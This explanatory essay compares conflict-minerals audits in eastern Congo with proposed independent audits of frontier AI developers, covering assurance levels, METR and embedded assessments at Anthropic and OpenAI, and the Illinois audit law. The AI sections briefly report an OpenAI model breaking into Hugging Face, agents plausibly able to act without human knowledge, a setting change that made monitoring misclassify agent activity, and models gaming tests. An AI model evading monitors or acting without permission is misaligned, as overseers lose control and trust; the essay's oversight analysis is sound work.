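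| AAL-3 | Full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The whole company, for years | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Also tamper-evident records, hardware tests and unannounced inspections | Very little | The whole company, continuously | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor can find a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests but would miss a model the company had kept secret. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, which can expose cherry-picked results. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They stress that their cost estimates are rough.

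AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, mainly because auditors lack reliable ways to detect what a company hides. To rule out a secret model, auditors would have to account for all the computing power the company uses, with records it couldn't falsify. AAL-4 also requires hardware that can prove what it has run. Auditors need a secure way to study a model's weights, too. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one system that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that if serious investment began soon, AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but they called both dates uncertain.

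Accounting for a developer's computing power resembles the stock check at a smelter. However, the 10 percent tolerance allowed in the smelter check would be far too loose for AI, because a tenth of a large developer's computing power might be enough to train a dangerous model.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has done much of the published work so far. METR (2026) examined a section of Anthropic's February risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI could dangerously speed up AI research before fully automating it.

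METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the model's record since release had provided better evidence. A pass or fail verdict would have hidden this distinction. METR published its review of the original text and a second review of the changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see what the criticism had achieved.

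Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared models and internal information with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR judged that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR could disclose non-public facts only with the companies' approval, which significantly limits a report about their own weaknesses.

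### Assessors inside the companies

An embedded assessor has much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee, and usually works in the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues describe the first such assessment, in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses. For example, changing one setting caused Anthropic's systems to misclassify an agent's activity, which made it much less likely that anyone would monitor it. METR thought an outsider without knowledge of the company's infrastructure would have been unlikely to spot this.

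OpenAI first let in embedded assessors after its models broke into Hugging Face. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They could not query the model involved or view the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In October, METR reported that one employee from each group had since spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities.

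Both chief executives promised employee-like access in September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

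In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. The research group Transluce will spend six weeks on site checking how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings.

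Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms Apollo accepted. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee's warning could therefore stay private if no document supports it. But Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, which makes it harder to hide a problem completely.

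Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme does not provide the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged. The criticism seems fair, since the assessors get access only to selected material for particular projects, though this is still much more than most developers allow. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for embedded assessments, but this commits them to very little.

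These assessments have mostly covered the models, the monitoring and the companies' arguments about risk. None of the published ones appears to review compliance with a whole safety framework, although Illinois will require such reviews.

### The audit requirement in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Latham & Watkins notes that the audit requirement starts in 2028. Congress could override the law before then. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

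Developers must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the law's section on frameworks, which requires them to publish a framework and follow it. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the auditor therefore checks a company against its own standards.

Illinois is so far the only American state to require outside audits of AI developers. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement in the RAISE Act but removed it after months of negotiation, and California dropped its audit requirement before passing SB 53. The EU's code of practice calls for outside tests of models rather than a yearly audit of the company. Cooley (2026) points to audit requirements for online services in the EU's Digital Services Act and a South Carolina law on design for children, but these concern online content. Companies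 that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, made a legally non-binding pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

### Who pays the auditor

If a developer "retains" its auditor under the Illinois law, it chooses the firm and presumably pays it, as a smelter does. But AI developers have no intermediary like the Responsible Minerals Initiative, so they can choose a lenient auditor more easily than smelters can.

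Brundage and colleagues propose detailed rules to keep auditors independent of AI developers, but the rules don't solve the problem. Lead auditors would hold no direct shares in the company, audit firms would keep audits separate from consulting, and people who move between an auditor and a developer would observe a cooling-off period. No audit firm would depend heavily on one client, though the usual limits of 10 or 15 percent of yearly fees may be unworkable with so few developers. The fee would not depend on the result. An auditor may still go easy on a company in the hope of being hired again, so Brundage and colleagues called for progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, somebody other than the developer would have to pay.

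Donations could make auditors less dependent on fees. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it probably depends less on fees than an ordinary audit firm would. But it still depends on developers for access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw that access at any time. He also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

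These are real conflicts of interest, and an accounting firm with similar ties might have to decline the work. But the record so far is more encouraging than Gyges suggests. METR publicly rejected Anthropic's evidence in May, and Anthropic gave METR more access in October. A developer might react differently to a more damaging finding, so a law or a long contract should ideally protect the assessor's access. A company's oversight body could also choose the auditor instead of its managers. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August risk report but had not used it when the report came out.

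### What the auditor can see

An AI auditor who tests only a developer's best-known product sees too little, as does a conflict minerals auditor who looks at one smelter at a time. The developer may have a more dangerous model in its laboratory, or may have given a customer a version with fewer safeguards. Even a sound test goes out of date when the developer connects the product to a new tool or relaxes a filter.

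The AI proposals deal with the scope of audits better than with payment. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including unreleased models, computing power, security and how managers make decisions. The Hugging Face break-in supports their view, because an audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed the unreleased model involved. Embedded assessors can also follow a lead from one system to another if their agreement allows it. OpenAI's agreements are narrow. METR's first assessment covers one training run, and Apollo starts with a selection of models and data.

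Having few assessors is useful here, even though it makes them hard to replace. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can recognise a weakness at one company that it has already seen at the other. An auditor of a single smelter can't make that comparison. Confidentiality agreements may limit how much METR can pass on, but it can still use what it has learned to decide where to look.

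### What a pass means

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its assurance level, its scope, anything it left out and the auditor's reservations, so that people don't read a pass as proof of safety. In their example of a conclusion at assurance level AAL-1, auditors with three weeks of limited access found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

Under the proposal, a certificate would also list the model version, safeguards and other conditions on which it rests, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if any of them changed materially. Company governance might need a thorough review once or twice a year, while a new release or a serious incident would trigger one immediately. Software would monitor faster changes. Smelters' audits, by comparison, are valid for a fixed term. Deciding which changes are material is difficult because developers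 update their systems constantly and experts have not agreed on a threshold.

These measures would help careful readers, but there will be strong pressure to simplify. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help developers win contracts and to help their customers show that they took reasonable care. Customers will want a certificate they can show to a court or an insurer, much as Samsung cited a smelter's audit when questioned about smuggled coltan. A company could advertise that it had passed an audit without mentioning that the auditor took most of the company's statements on trust. Regulators could reduce this risk by forbidding companies to cite an audit without stating its level and date.

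### Who checks the auditor

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body to oversee AI auditors, a form of oversight that smelters' auditors lack. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body would set standards with government approval, inspect auditors' work and revoke the accreditation of bad auditors. Auditors would also have to record their methods and evidence well enough for someone else to repeat the work.

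This solves the problem in principle. But the US Department of Commerce neglected its duty to assess minerals audits, which suggests that an AI oversight body would need its own staff and budget as well as a mandate. It would also need experts who don't work for the auditors or the developers, and there are few. For now, the main check is that METR and others publish enough for critics to challenge their work.

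### Auditing without an agreed standard

A sceptic could object that all this is premature, because a smelter's auditor can weigh metal but nobody has a comparable unit for the danger of an AI model. Brundage and colleagues concede that no accepted set of audit criteria is detailed enough for frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues report that tests are also becoming less reliable, because models increasingly exploit loopholes in them and recognise that they are tests. More access does not fix this by itself, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Anthropic's survey, for example, was flawed even though the company had full access to its own staff.

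The best reply is that auditors develop standards by doing audits. When METR criticized the survey, it gave specific advice that any developer can now follow, including using a larger sample and getting more detailed answers. Access has also grown, from one METR employee at Anthropic in March to six in October. A group of evaluators has published AEF-1, a first standard for independence, access and disclosing conflicts of interest. Assessors can also make progress without a general measure of danger. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposes that they try to verify or refute particular claims, such as that training did not reward a model for undermining its controls.

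Practice can also entrench a weak standard, such as auditing each smelter separately. In AI, developers have a large say in the early rules because they decide which assessors to admit. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time for the company to fix problems before publication. That makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it would be a bad general rule for findings that merely embarrass the company.

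Illinois has a good reason to start with compliance reviews, since they need the least new science. But like California's fines, they give developers a reason to make vague promises. Illinois could reduce this problem before 2028 by requiring auditors to list the commitments that were too vague to check. This would encourage developers to write frameworks auditors can test, and show critics which parts to question.

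## How buyers left eastern Congo

Many companies stopped buying minerals from eastern Congo in 2010 and 2011, about three years before the first reports under the American minerals rule were due. Smelter audits and ore tags were supposed to let careful companies keep buying there, but these systems were not yet widely in use.

### From the law to the boycott

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010. The SEC had not yet written its rule, so companies did not know how much tracing it would require.

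That September, President Joseph Kabila of the DRC banned artisanal mining (independent digging with hand tools) in the provinces of North Kivu, South Kivu and Maniema. He said he wanted to drive "mafia groups" out of the industry. A week later, his mining minister said the ban covered only the 3T minerals, but people remained confused about gold. Official tin exports from North Kivu fell to zero.

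The government lifted the ban on 10 March 2011, but traders had only three weeks to benefit. From 1 April, large electronics companies refused to buy from smelters that could not prove their minerals had not funded the conflict. Parker and Vadheim (2014), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, report that exporters shipped their stockpiles between the two dates. According to Stoop and colleagues, two industry coalitions whose members included Apple, HP, Dell, Microsoft, Motorola and Nokia took part in the boycott. Because of the boycott, the Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80 percent of eastern Congo's tin, stopped buying from the country. Some Chinese companies kept buying, at up to 80 percent below the world price.

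### Why leaving was cheaper than tracing

Most buyers could manage without Congolese ore. Parker and Vadheim cite estimates that the DRC supplied 15 to 20 percent of the world's tantalum, 6 to 8 percent of its tin, 2 to 4 percent of its tungsten and less than 1 percent of its gold. Although manufacturers can't easily replace tin with another metal, they can buy it from other countries.

Suppose a smelter buys 100 tonnes of tin ore a month, seven of them from eastern Congo. To keep buying those seven tonnes, it has to find out who controls the mines and who taxes the roads, then convince its customers that its findings are right. It can avoid this work by buying slightly more from its other suppliers. The smelter also mixes its ore, so it could lose the customers for all 100 tonnes if the origin of those seven is in doubt.

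Manufacturers had a similar reason to leave, because the American rule required less work from companies that bought their metals elsewhere.

Tantalum was harder to replace, especially since some companies also avoided the neighbouring countries, but other producers could supply enough. Moreau-Kastler (2025) estimates in *No Blood in my Mobile* that countries outside the region exported 22 percent more tin, tantalum and tungsten after 2010 than they otherwise would have.

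### How far exports fell

Moreau-Kastler used trade records for 152 exporting countries from 2006 to 2017. The study covers the 3T but not gold, because the trade data for gold were poor. Its method extends difference-in-differences, which estimates a policy's effect by comparing how affected and less affected places change over time. Moreau-Kastler compared the 3T with other minerals, such as copper and cobalt, and the DRC and its neighbours with the rest of the world, before and after 2010. A worldwide change in demand for tin, or a war that disrupted all Congolese mining, should therefore not distort the result.

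The best-known result is a 76 percent fall in the value of the region's 3T exports, compared with what they would have been if they had kept pace with the other minerals. Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin describe it as a fall "across most trading partners". In the working paper, the figure is for exports to countries that are not "legal havens", Moreau-Kastler's term for places whose laws make it easy to hide who is trading what. For all destinations together, the estimated fall is about 58 percent, but it varies so much between countries that it is not statistically significant.

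By tonnage, the region's 3T exports fell to 90 percent of their 2009 level in 2010 and to 60 percent in 2011. World prices were rising at the time and the region's exports of other metals were growing, so the fall in tonnage understates how much the 3T trade lost.

Buyers that the American rule did not cover also bought less from Congo. Exports to the United States fell by 64 percent relative to the comparison minerals, and exports to Japan, China and Indonesia fell by similar amounts. Many smelters in those three countries supply American companies, so they also had reason to avoid Congolese ore.

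### How rerouting makes a supply chain look clean

Some of the trade moved to the havens, whose average share of the region's 3T exports rose from 41 percent before 2010 to 56 percent afterwards.

In a disguised sale, a trader in eastern Congo could sell ore to a shell company abroad whose owners are secret. The shell company sells it to a smelter in a haven, which mixes it with ore from elsewhere. The smelter exports the metal to a parts maker in China, which supplies an American manufacturer. When the manufacturer asks where the metal came from, the parts maker names a smelter far from any war. The manufacturer may then honestly report that it found no link to Congo.

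Secrecy protects each stage of the trade. In 2013, UN investigators identified King Wood, a trader in conflict coltan based in a letterbox building in Hong Kong, but could not identify its owners or customers. In Dubai, officials recorded a metal's last country of transit as its origin, so a refiner there could avoid asking about the mine.

Moreau-Kastler found signs that some of this metal reached American supply chains. After 2010, American imports of the 3T from the havens roughly doubled relative to the comparison trade. The havens also sold more to countries with many smelters that supplied American companies. For several combinations of haven and metal, the haven's imports from producers other than Congo were too small to account for these sales, which suggests that some of the metal was Congolese. This evidence is not conclusive, because a haven with its own mines, such as Malaysia,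 could also have used local ore.

In the September 2025 version of their study, Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin estimate that about 24 percent of the lost trade went through havens. A later version lowers the estimate to 18 percent. For every $100 of exports that ordinary buyers would have bought without the law, they bought only $23.50. In Moreau-Kastler's model, they would have bought about $37 if the havens had not been available. The havens therefore account for about $13.70 of the $76.50 lost, or 18 percent.

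Even 18 percent may overstate deliberate evasion. The increase came mainly from Malaysia, Switzerland, Luxembourg and Liechtenstein, all of which process metal. Hong Kong and Dubai, where hiding a trade is especially easy, bought less than before. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank and the Huawei Shock on DRC Tin Exports* (Nagamori and Nishimura, 2025) reports that Malaysia and Thailand, both on the list of havens, had smelters in the industry's certification scheme. Properly tagged tin sent to a certified Malaysian smelter would therefore count as trade diverted to a haven. Moreau-Kastler checked that the results did not depend on Thailand, but the problem remains for Malaysia, because trade records do not show whether ore was tagged or smuggled.

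### What miners lost

Before the law, between 710,000 and 860,000 people worked as artisanal miners in the five eastern provinces. Many dug for gold, which smugglers kept exporting, so not all of them lost their livelihoods. Stoop and colleagues estimate that hundreds of thousands did. Traders, porters and shopkeepers who depended on the miners' spending also lost income.

Evidence points to a sharp drop in work for miners, though no study described here tracked their earnings directly. Satellite images show that forest clearing, a rough sign of mining, slowed around 3T mines in the targeted area but not around gold mines or 3T mines elsewhere. Some miners moved to the gold fields.

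Those who could still sell 3T ore received less for it. Moreau-Kastler estimates that the price at the mine fell by 16.45 percent. This estimate comes from an economic model that measures prices against a reference price index in Japan, not from a survey of prices, although Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin present it as an observed fall. It is also an average over the whole region, including countries far from the fighting. A miner in eastern Congo whose only remaining customer demanded a discount of up to 80 percent probably lost much more.

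Rerouting trade through the havens limited the fall in price. In the model, the price would have fallen by 18.9 percent without them. This trade helped militias sell their ore, but by supporting the price it may also have helped miners who had no connection with militias and could not afford certification. Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin are unsure how far the loss of trade hurt armed groups rather than local people.

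### Infant deaths near the mines

The most serious estimate of harm comes from Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights*. They used a 2013–14 health survey, in which mothers listed their children's births and deaths, to check whether each of 7,697 children born in eastern Congo between 2007 and 2012 survived to a first birthday.

Parker and colleagues identified villages within 20 kilometres of a 3T mine and inside the area that the American law or Kabila's ban targeted. They compared these with villages near 3T mines outside the area, and with villages inside it but farther from the mines. Before 2010, infant mortality followed roughly similar trends in all three groups.

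After the law, infant mortality in the targeted villages rose by an estimated 86 deaths per 1,000 births relative to the comparison villages, a 143 percent increase from the earlier rate of 60 per 1,000. The journal version, *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (2016), puts the increase at "at least 143 percent". Stoop and colleagues also quote a 143 percent increase from Parker and Vadheim, but that is a separate finding about the probability of looting.

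The 143 percent estimate depends heavily on what would have happened without the law. Near 3T mines outside the targeted area, infant mortality fell by about 60 per 1,000 relative to villages farther from mines, probably because high metal prices brought in money. Parker and colleagues assume the targeted villages would have seen a similar improvement without the law, and they count its loss as part of the harm. Mortality in the targeted villages rose by 26 per 1,000, or 43 percent, when compared only with other villages inside the area.

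Even if the targeted villages had not been targeted, their infant death rate could hardly have fallen by the full 60, because it started at 60 and almost no infants would have died. The villages outside the area started from a higher rate and had more room to improve. But a mining boom would probably have saved some infants in the targeted villages too, so the best estimate seems to lie between 43 and 143 percent.

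The targeted group is also small, with only 23 villages. When Parker and colleagues allowed for similarities between villages in the same district, two of their six estimates were no longer statistically significant, including the one that produced the 143 percent figure. The estimates that compared children born to the same mother before and after the law remained significant. There was also no clear increase in deaths near gold mines, which the boycott barely affected. This makes it less likely that something else happening in mining areas caused the deaths.

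Parker and colleagues suggest that mothers could no longer afford or find basic health care. Across eastern Congo, the share of mothers who slept under a bed net, which protects against malaria, rose from 19 percent in 2007 to 58 percent in 2013. In the targeted villages, the share was about 18 percentage points lower than expected from the comparison villages. Fewer mothers there received care during pregnancy, too. This part of the evidence is weaker because the two surveys visited different villages. Armed conflict does not seem to have been the main cause, since accounting for nearby fighting hardly changed the result.

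Infant mortality also rose near mines where no armed group had been present. The boycott harmed families there even though their mines were not financing a militia.

### Separating the law from Kabila's ban

Nobody has cleanly separated the effects of the two measures. Parker and colleagues treat the law, the ban and the boycott as one event because they think the law triggered the other two. But Kabila may have had his own reasons for the ban. Some scholars argue that the government wanted to remove unregistered miners from land it had promised to industrial companies. If he would have imposed the ban without the law, then he, rather than the law, was responsible for part of the harm in the first six months.

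The ban can't explain everything, because exports stayed low after it ended in March 2011. The electronics companies' refusal began three weeks later. Parker and colleagues still found a large rise in infant mortality when they left out children born in 2010, and most of the remaining children born after the law lived all or most of their first year after the ban. Moreau-Kastler found that exports to ordinary buyers remained below the expected level in every two-year period up to 2016–17. That study also covered neighbouring countries where Kabila had no authority.

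A better test would be to compare districts inside and outside Kabila's ban. According to Stoop and colleagues, the targeted area had 27 districts, and the ban covered 22 of them. The other five were on the American map of conflict mines but outside the ban, though five districts may be too few for a firm answer.

The law's effect is even harder to separate from that of the campaign that produced it. Activists were already linking phones to the war, and some electronics companies might have stopped buying without the law. But the companies set their deadline for stopping within nine months of the law's passage, so the law probably at least hastened their decision.

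### How much trade came back

Defenders of the law argue that the disruption was temporary. Once people could tag ore near the mines, companies could set up closed supply chains, in which known mines, exporters, smelters and manufacturers trade only with one another. A manufacturer could then buy Congolese metal without having to trust an open market.

The region's 3T exports returned to their earlier volume by 2017, according to Moreau-Kastler. But seven years is a long wait for a miner, and exports of the comparison minerals had grown in the meantime. Schütte, cited by Nagamori and Nishimura, found that the region's export records and other countries' import records differed widely before 2011 but matched closely after 2012, and credits due diligence with reducing smuggling. The match is encouraging, but it would not reveal Congolese ore smuggled into Rwanda and exported as Rwandan, because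 both sets of records would list Rwanda as the source.

Most of the tin trade came back through a few buyers. Nagamori and Nishimura found that after the SEC adopted its rule in August 2012, nearly all of the DRC's recorded tin exports went to Malaysia and Thailand, and direct sales to China almost disappeared. Before the rule, a 1 percent rise in the price of Congolese tin would have cut demand by about 27 percent, because buyers could easily go elsewhere. Afterwards, price had no measurable effect on demand. Nagamori and Nishimura call this a "captive market", in which certification determined who traded with whom. Sellers who depend on a few certified smelters have little bargaining power, so miners could be worse off even after buyers returned.

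The estimates are uncertain because reliable export prices were missing for much of the period, so Nagamori and Nishimura had to infer the effect of prices from exchange rates. Almost all the tin also went to two countries, which left little variation from which to measure any effect. The trade records do clearly show the change in destinations.

The market opened up after May 2019, when the United States restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei and Chinese manufacturers rushed to stock up on tin, buying outside the established certified channels. It had not opened up when the SEC's staff relaxed the rule in 2017. The law's defenders are right that closed supply chains brought some buyers back, but much of the later competition came from buyers who bypassed those chains.

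Lawmakers and companies could have reduced the early damage by giving mines time to join a tracing system before buyers had to prove where their ore came from. Parker and colleagues suggest better-targeted certification, together with aid for health care and incomes near the mines. Their study ends with children born in 2012, and conditions may have improved later.

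## Whether conflict minerals rules reduced violence

Congress expected armed groups in eastern Congo to face pressure to stop fighting once they could no longer profit from minerals. Buyers left, and 3T exports fell sharply. Yet most researchers who measured the effect found more violence afterwards, mainly around gold mines. One large study, however, found that mining areas became less violent relative to other places after companies began to report in 2014. All this research concerns the American law, because the European one has applied only since 2021.

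### How losing a mine's income can make a militia more violent

An armed group that taxes a mine needs the miners to keep working. If it took everything they had, or let another group rob them, they would leave and it would have nothing to tax. So it has a selfish reason to keep some order, though it may do so brutally. A UN official told GAO that groups had executed miners who refused to pay. Economists call such a group a "stationary bandit", unlike a roving bandit, which steals what it can and moves on.

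In an invented example, a militia taxes 200 miners at a tin mine $1 a day each, 25 days a month, which raises $60,000 a year. The militia could loot the nearby villages for $6,000 instead, but then the miners would flee. It could also leave the tin mine and attack a rival's gold mine worth $48,000 a year. With an even chance of winning, and $10,000 in expected losses of men and weapons, the attack is worth $14,000 on average.

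Then buyers stop taking the tin. Only 40 miners stay, and they can afford just 25 cents a day.

| The militia's choice (invented numbers) | Value over a year before the boycott | Value over a year after it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and tax the tin mine | $60,000 | $3,000 |
| Loot the villages and move on | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Fight for the gold mine | $14,000 | $14,000 |

The militia now does best by attacking the gold mine. A weaker militia, with a one-in-four chance of winning, could expect only $2,000 from an attack, so it would loot instead. The boycott has cut both militias' incomes, as intended, but the people living nearby are in more danger.

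Parker and Vadheim proposed that gold attracts displaced armed groups because the boycott hardly affected it. Most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, which the American rule doesn't cover. Smuggling also pays well because it avoids the cost of legal export. The non-profit IMPACT, which GAO cites, estimated in 2021 that this cost was 12 or 19 percent of the value of gold from small-scale mines, depending on the province.

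Militias may also have found it easier to recruit. In *Good Intentions Gone Bad?* (2023), Jeffrey Bloem found that the number of workers at 3T mines fell by 42 to 51 percent. He suggests that miners who lost their income had more reason to join an armed group.

Defenders of the law can argue that any increase in violence is temporary. A militia can't loot the same village forever, and it may eventually run out of money for weapons and fighters. The state could then take over and restore order. Stoop and colleagues set out this argument but doubt that it fits Congo, where the state also preys on miners. They cite research suggesting that Kabila's mining ban merely moved control of some mines from rebels and disloyal army units to officers and politicians loyal to him. Still, violence could in principle rise at first and fall later, so a study's findings may depend on how many years it covers.

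### Violence in the targeted districts

The studies take their figures on violence from Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), a non-profit that collects reports of battles and attacks from the media, aid organisations and local observers. Most of the studies compare the districts that the law or Kabila's ban targeted with the rest of eastern Congo, before and after July 2010.

Parker and Vadheim were the first to study how the rules affected violence, using 659 small-scale mines and data on violence from 2004 to 2012. They found that looting became at least 143 percent more likely and that battles also became more likely in targeted districts with gold.

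Surveyors had compiled that list of mines between 2008 and 2010, and may have missed the less accessible ones. Stoop and colleagues used a later list of 2,282 mines and added three years of data, up to 2015. Before the law, targeted districts had a 12.7 percent chance of at least one battle in a given month. In a targeted district with the average number of gold mines, about 47, that chance rose by 44 percent, to roughly 18 percent. Looting became 51 percent more likely and violence against civilians 28 percent more likely. In the quarter of targeted districts with the most gold mines, battles and looting both became more than twice as likely.

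These percentages measure only the part of the increase linked to gold, because Stoop and colleagues multiplied the effect of one additional gold mine by the average number of mines. In targeted districts without gold, they found no significant increase in battles, looting or violence against civilians. Riots became more common in the average targeted district, though this result is less certain. Some miners had lost their work and mining companies were pushing others off their land, so both groups had reason to riot.

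Bloem compared the DRC and its neighbours with countries the law didn't cover. He found that the law roughly doubled the probability of conflict in the DRC through 2016. His definition of conflict includes protests, some of which may have been peaceful, so the figure doesn't mean that killings doubled.

### GAO's analysis up to 2022

GAO extended the comparison to the end of 2022, covering 90 districts and cities, and found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. In targeted districts with an average number of gold mines, the chance of a violent event in a given month rose by 69 percent and the chance of a battle rose by 102 percent. As in the earlier study, these figures describe the increase linked to gold. GAO also estimated that violence rose in targeted districts in general, but it considered that estimate too uncertain to count as a finding.

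GAO compared each of eight neighbouring countries with a weighted mix of other poor countries that had experienced similar violence before 2010. The rule probably did not change the number of violent events in any of the eight over the next five years.

In *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (April 2026), Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues reported the same pattern for eastern Congo: no reduction in violence, a spread of violence across districts with gold, and no measurable effect around 3T mines. This isn't independent confirmation, because the four authors worked on GAO's report and the results in their tables are the same as GAO's.

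The tables are also more reliable than the text, which says that violent events became more likely in the targeted districts with the fewest 3T mines and in those with the most. The table shows that they became less likely in both groups, compared with targeted districts that had no 3T mines. GAO's appendix contains the same mistake, but a note elsewhere in its report describes the result correctly. "No measurable effect" is a fair summary of the average, but it leaves out some signs of improvement.

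### The evidence that reporting reduced conflict

Baik and colleagues divided Africa into about 10,000 squares, each 55 kilometres wide, and counted the conflicts in each from 2010 to 2019. They made three comparisons at once: before and after the first company reports in 2014, near mines and away from them, and inside and outside the ten countries the rule covers. If conflicts near mines fell by ten relative to other areas in the covered countries, and by four in the rest of Africa, they would attribute the difference of six to the rule. As in Moreau-Kastler's study of exports, this removes changes that affected all mines or a whole country.

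They found 34.6 percent fewer conflicts in the mining areas of the covered countries, relative to the other areas. The chance that a square had any conflict in a given year fell by 3.3 percentage points, a substantial change given an average of about 16 percent across Africa. The two groups of countries had followed similar trends before 2014, then diverged gradually, as one would expect if armed groups slowly lost their customers. The improvement came from non-democracies, where militias had probably found it easier to profit from mines.

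Baik and colleagues also tested whether high metal prices still led to fighting. Higher prices make a mine more worth fighting over, but less so if a militia can't sell the ore. After 2014, conflict near mines in the covered countries became less sensitive to prices. This is limited evidence, because the study found no statistically significant link between prices and conflict to begin with.

The most directly relevant evidence comes from small-scale mines in eastern Congo. Conflicts fell significantly after 2014 in districts where 3T mining was common, but there was weak evidence that they increased where gold mining was common.

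The 35 percent fall is relative to mining areas elsewhere. Baik and colleagues warn that conflict in the covered mining areas may have stayed roughly level while it grew in the others. That would still be a benefit if violence in the covered areas would otherwise have grown too. They also give some of the credit to tagging and certification programmes, which expanded over the same years.

### Whether the effect started in 2010 or 2014

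The studies disagree partly because they measure the law's effects from different starting dates. Baik and colleagues chose 2014 because companies could do little to trace their metals before then. The US government did not publish its list of smelters until late that year. Rockmore and colleagues reply that people reacted to the law long before the first report, citing Kabila's ban and the electronics companies' boycott. If they are right, Baik and colleagues are comparing two periods that were both affected by the law.

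Both sides could be right. Suppose a hypothetical district had 100 violent events a year before the law, 150 a year from 2010 to 2014, and 120 a year after that. Violence in the last period would be 20 percent lower than in 2010 to 2014 but 20 percent higher than before the law.

Some of the evidence fits this pattern. Using data up to 2012, Stoop and colleagues found a clear increase in looting and violence against civilians in the average targeted district. With three more years of data, they found a clear increase only where there was gold. But Rockmore and colleagues found no visible change in the targeted districts in 2014, which is hard to explain if the reports made a large difference there.

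GAO did not rely on the 35 percent estimate, partly because it combines the DRC with its neighbours and uses data that begin in 2010. Baik and colleagues had checked the trends back to 2007 and found that they supported the comparison. Their check makes the fall after 2014 more believable but doesn't show whether the improvement made up for the harm done between 2010 and 2014.

The right starting date depends on which decision is being evaluated. An analysis of whether Congress was wise to pass the law has to start in 2010 to include the boycott. Someone deciding whether to repeal the rule now should give more weight to what happened after 2014, because repeal can't undo the boycott.

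### The SEC's objections

The SEC criticised a draft of GAO's report, arguing that GAO blamed the reporting rule for the effects of the law behind it, inferred causes from flawed statistics, left out studies with different results and said too little about the weaknesses of the data on violence.

GAO answered that the law required the rule and set out its main features, so people who reacted to the law were also reacting to the rule. It ran extra tests, and its results hardly changed. But it softened its language in the final report, which describes the rule as "associated with" the spread of violence rather than as its cause.

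That was the right decision, because the targeted districts weren't chosen at random. Many were on the list because armed groups were active there. In 2012, for example, M23 captured the capital of North Kivu, which lies entirely in the targeted area. Its rebellion would probably have raised violence there even without the American law, and a comparison with calmer districts can't separate the effect of such a rebellion from the effect of the law.

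Violence rose most in the districts with the most gold mines, so a local rebellion is a less convincing explanation for the gold result. Gold prices rose over much of the period, but they do not easily explain the result either, because Stoop and colleagues and GAO both allowed for the effect of world prices on districts where people mine each metal.

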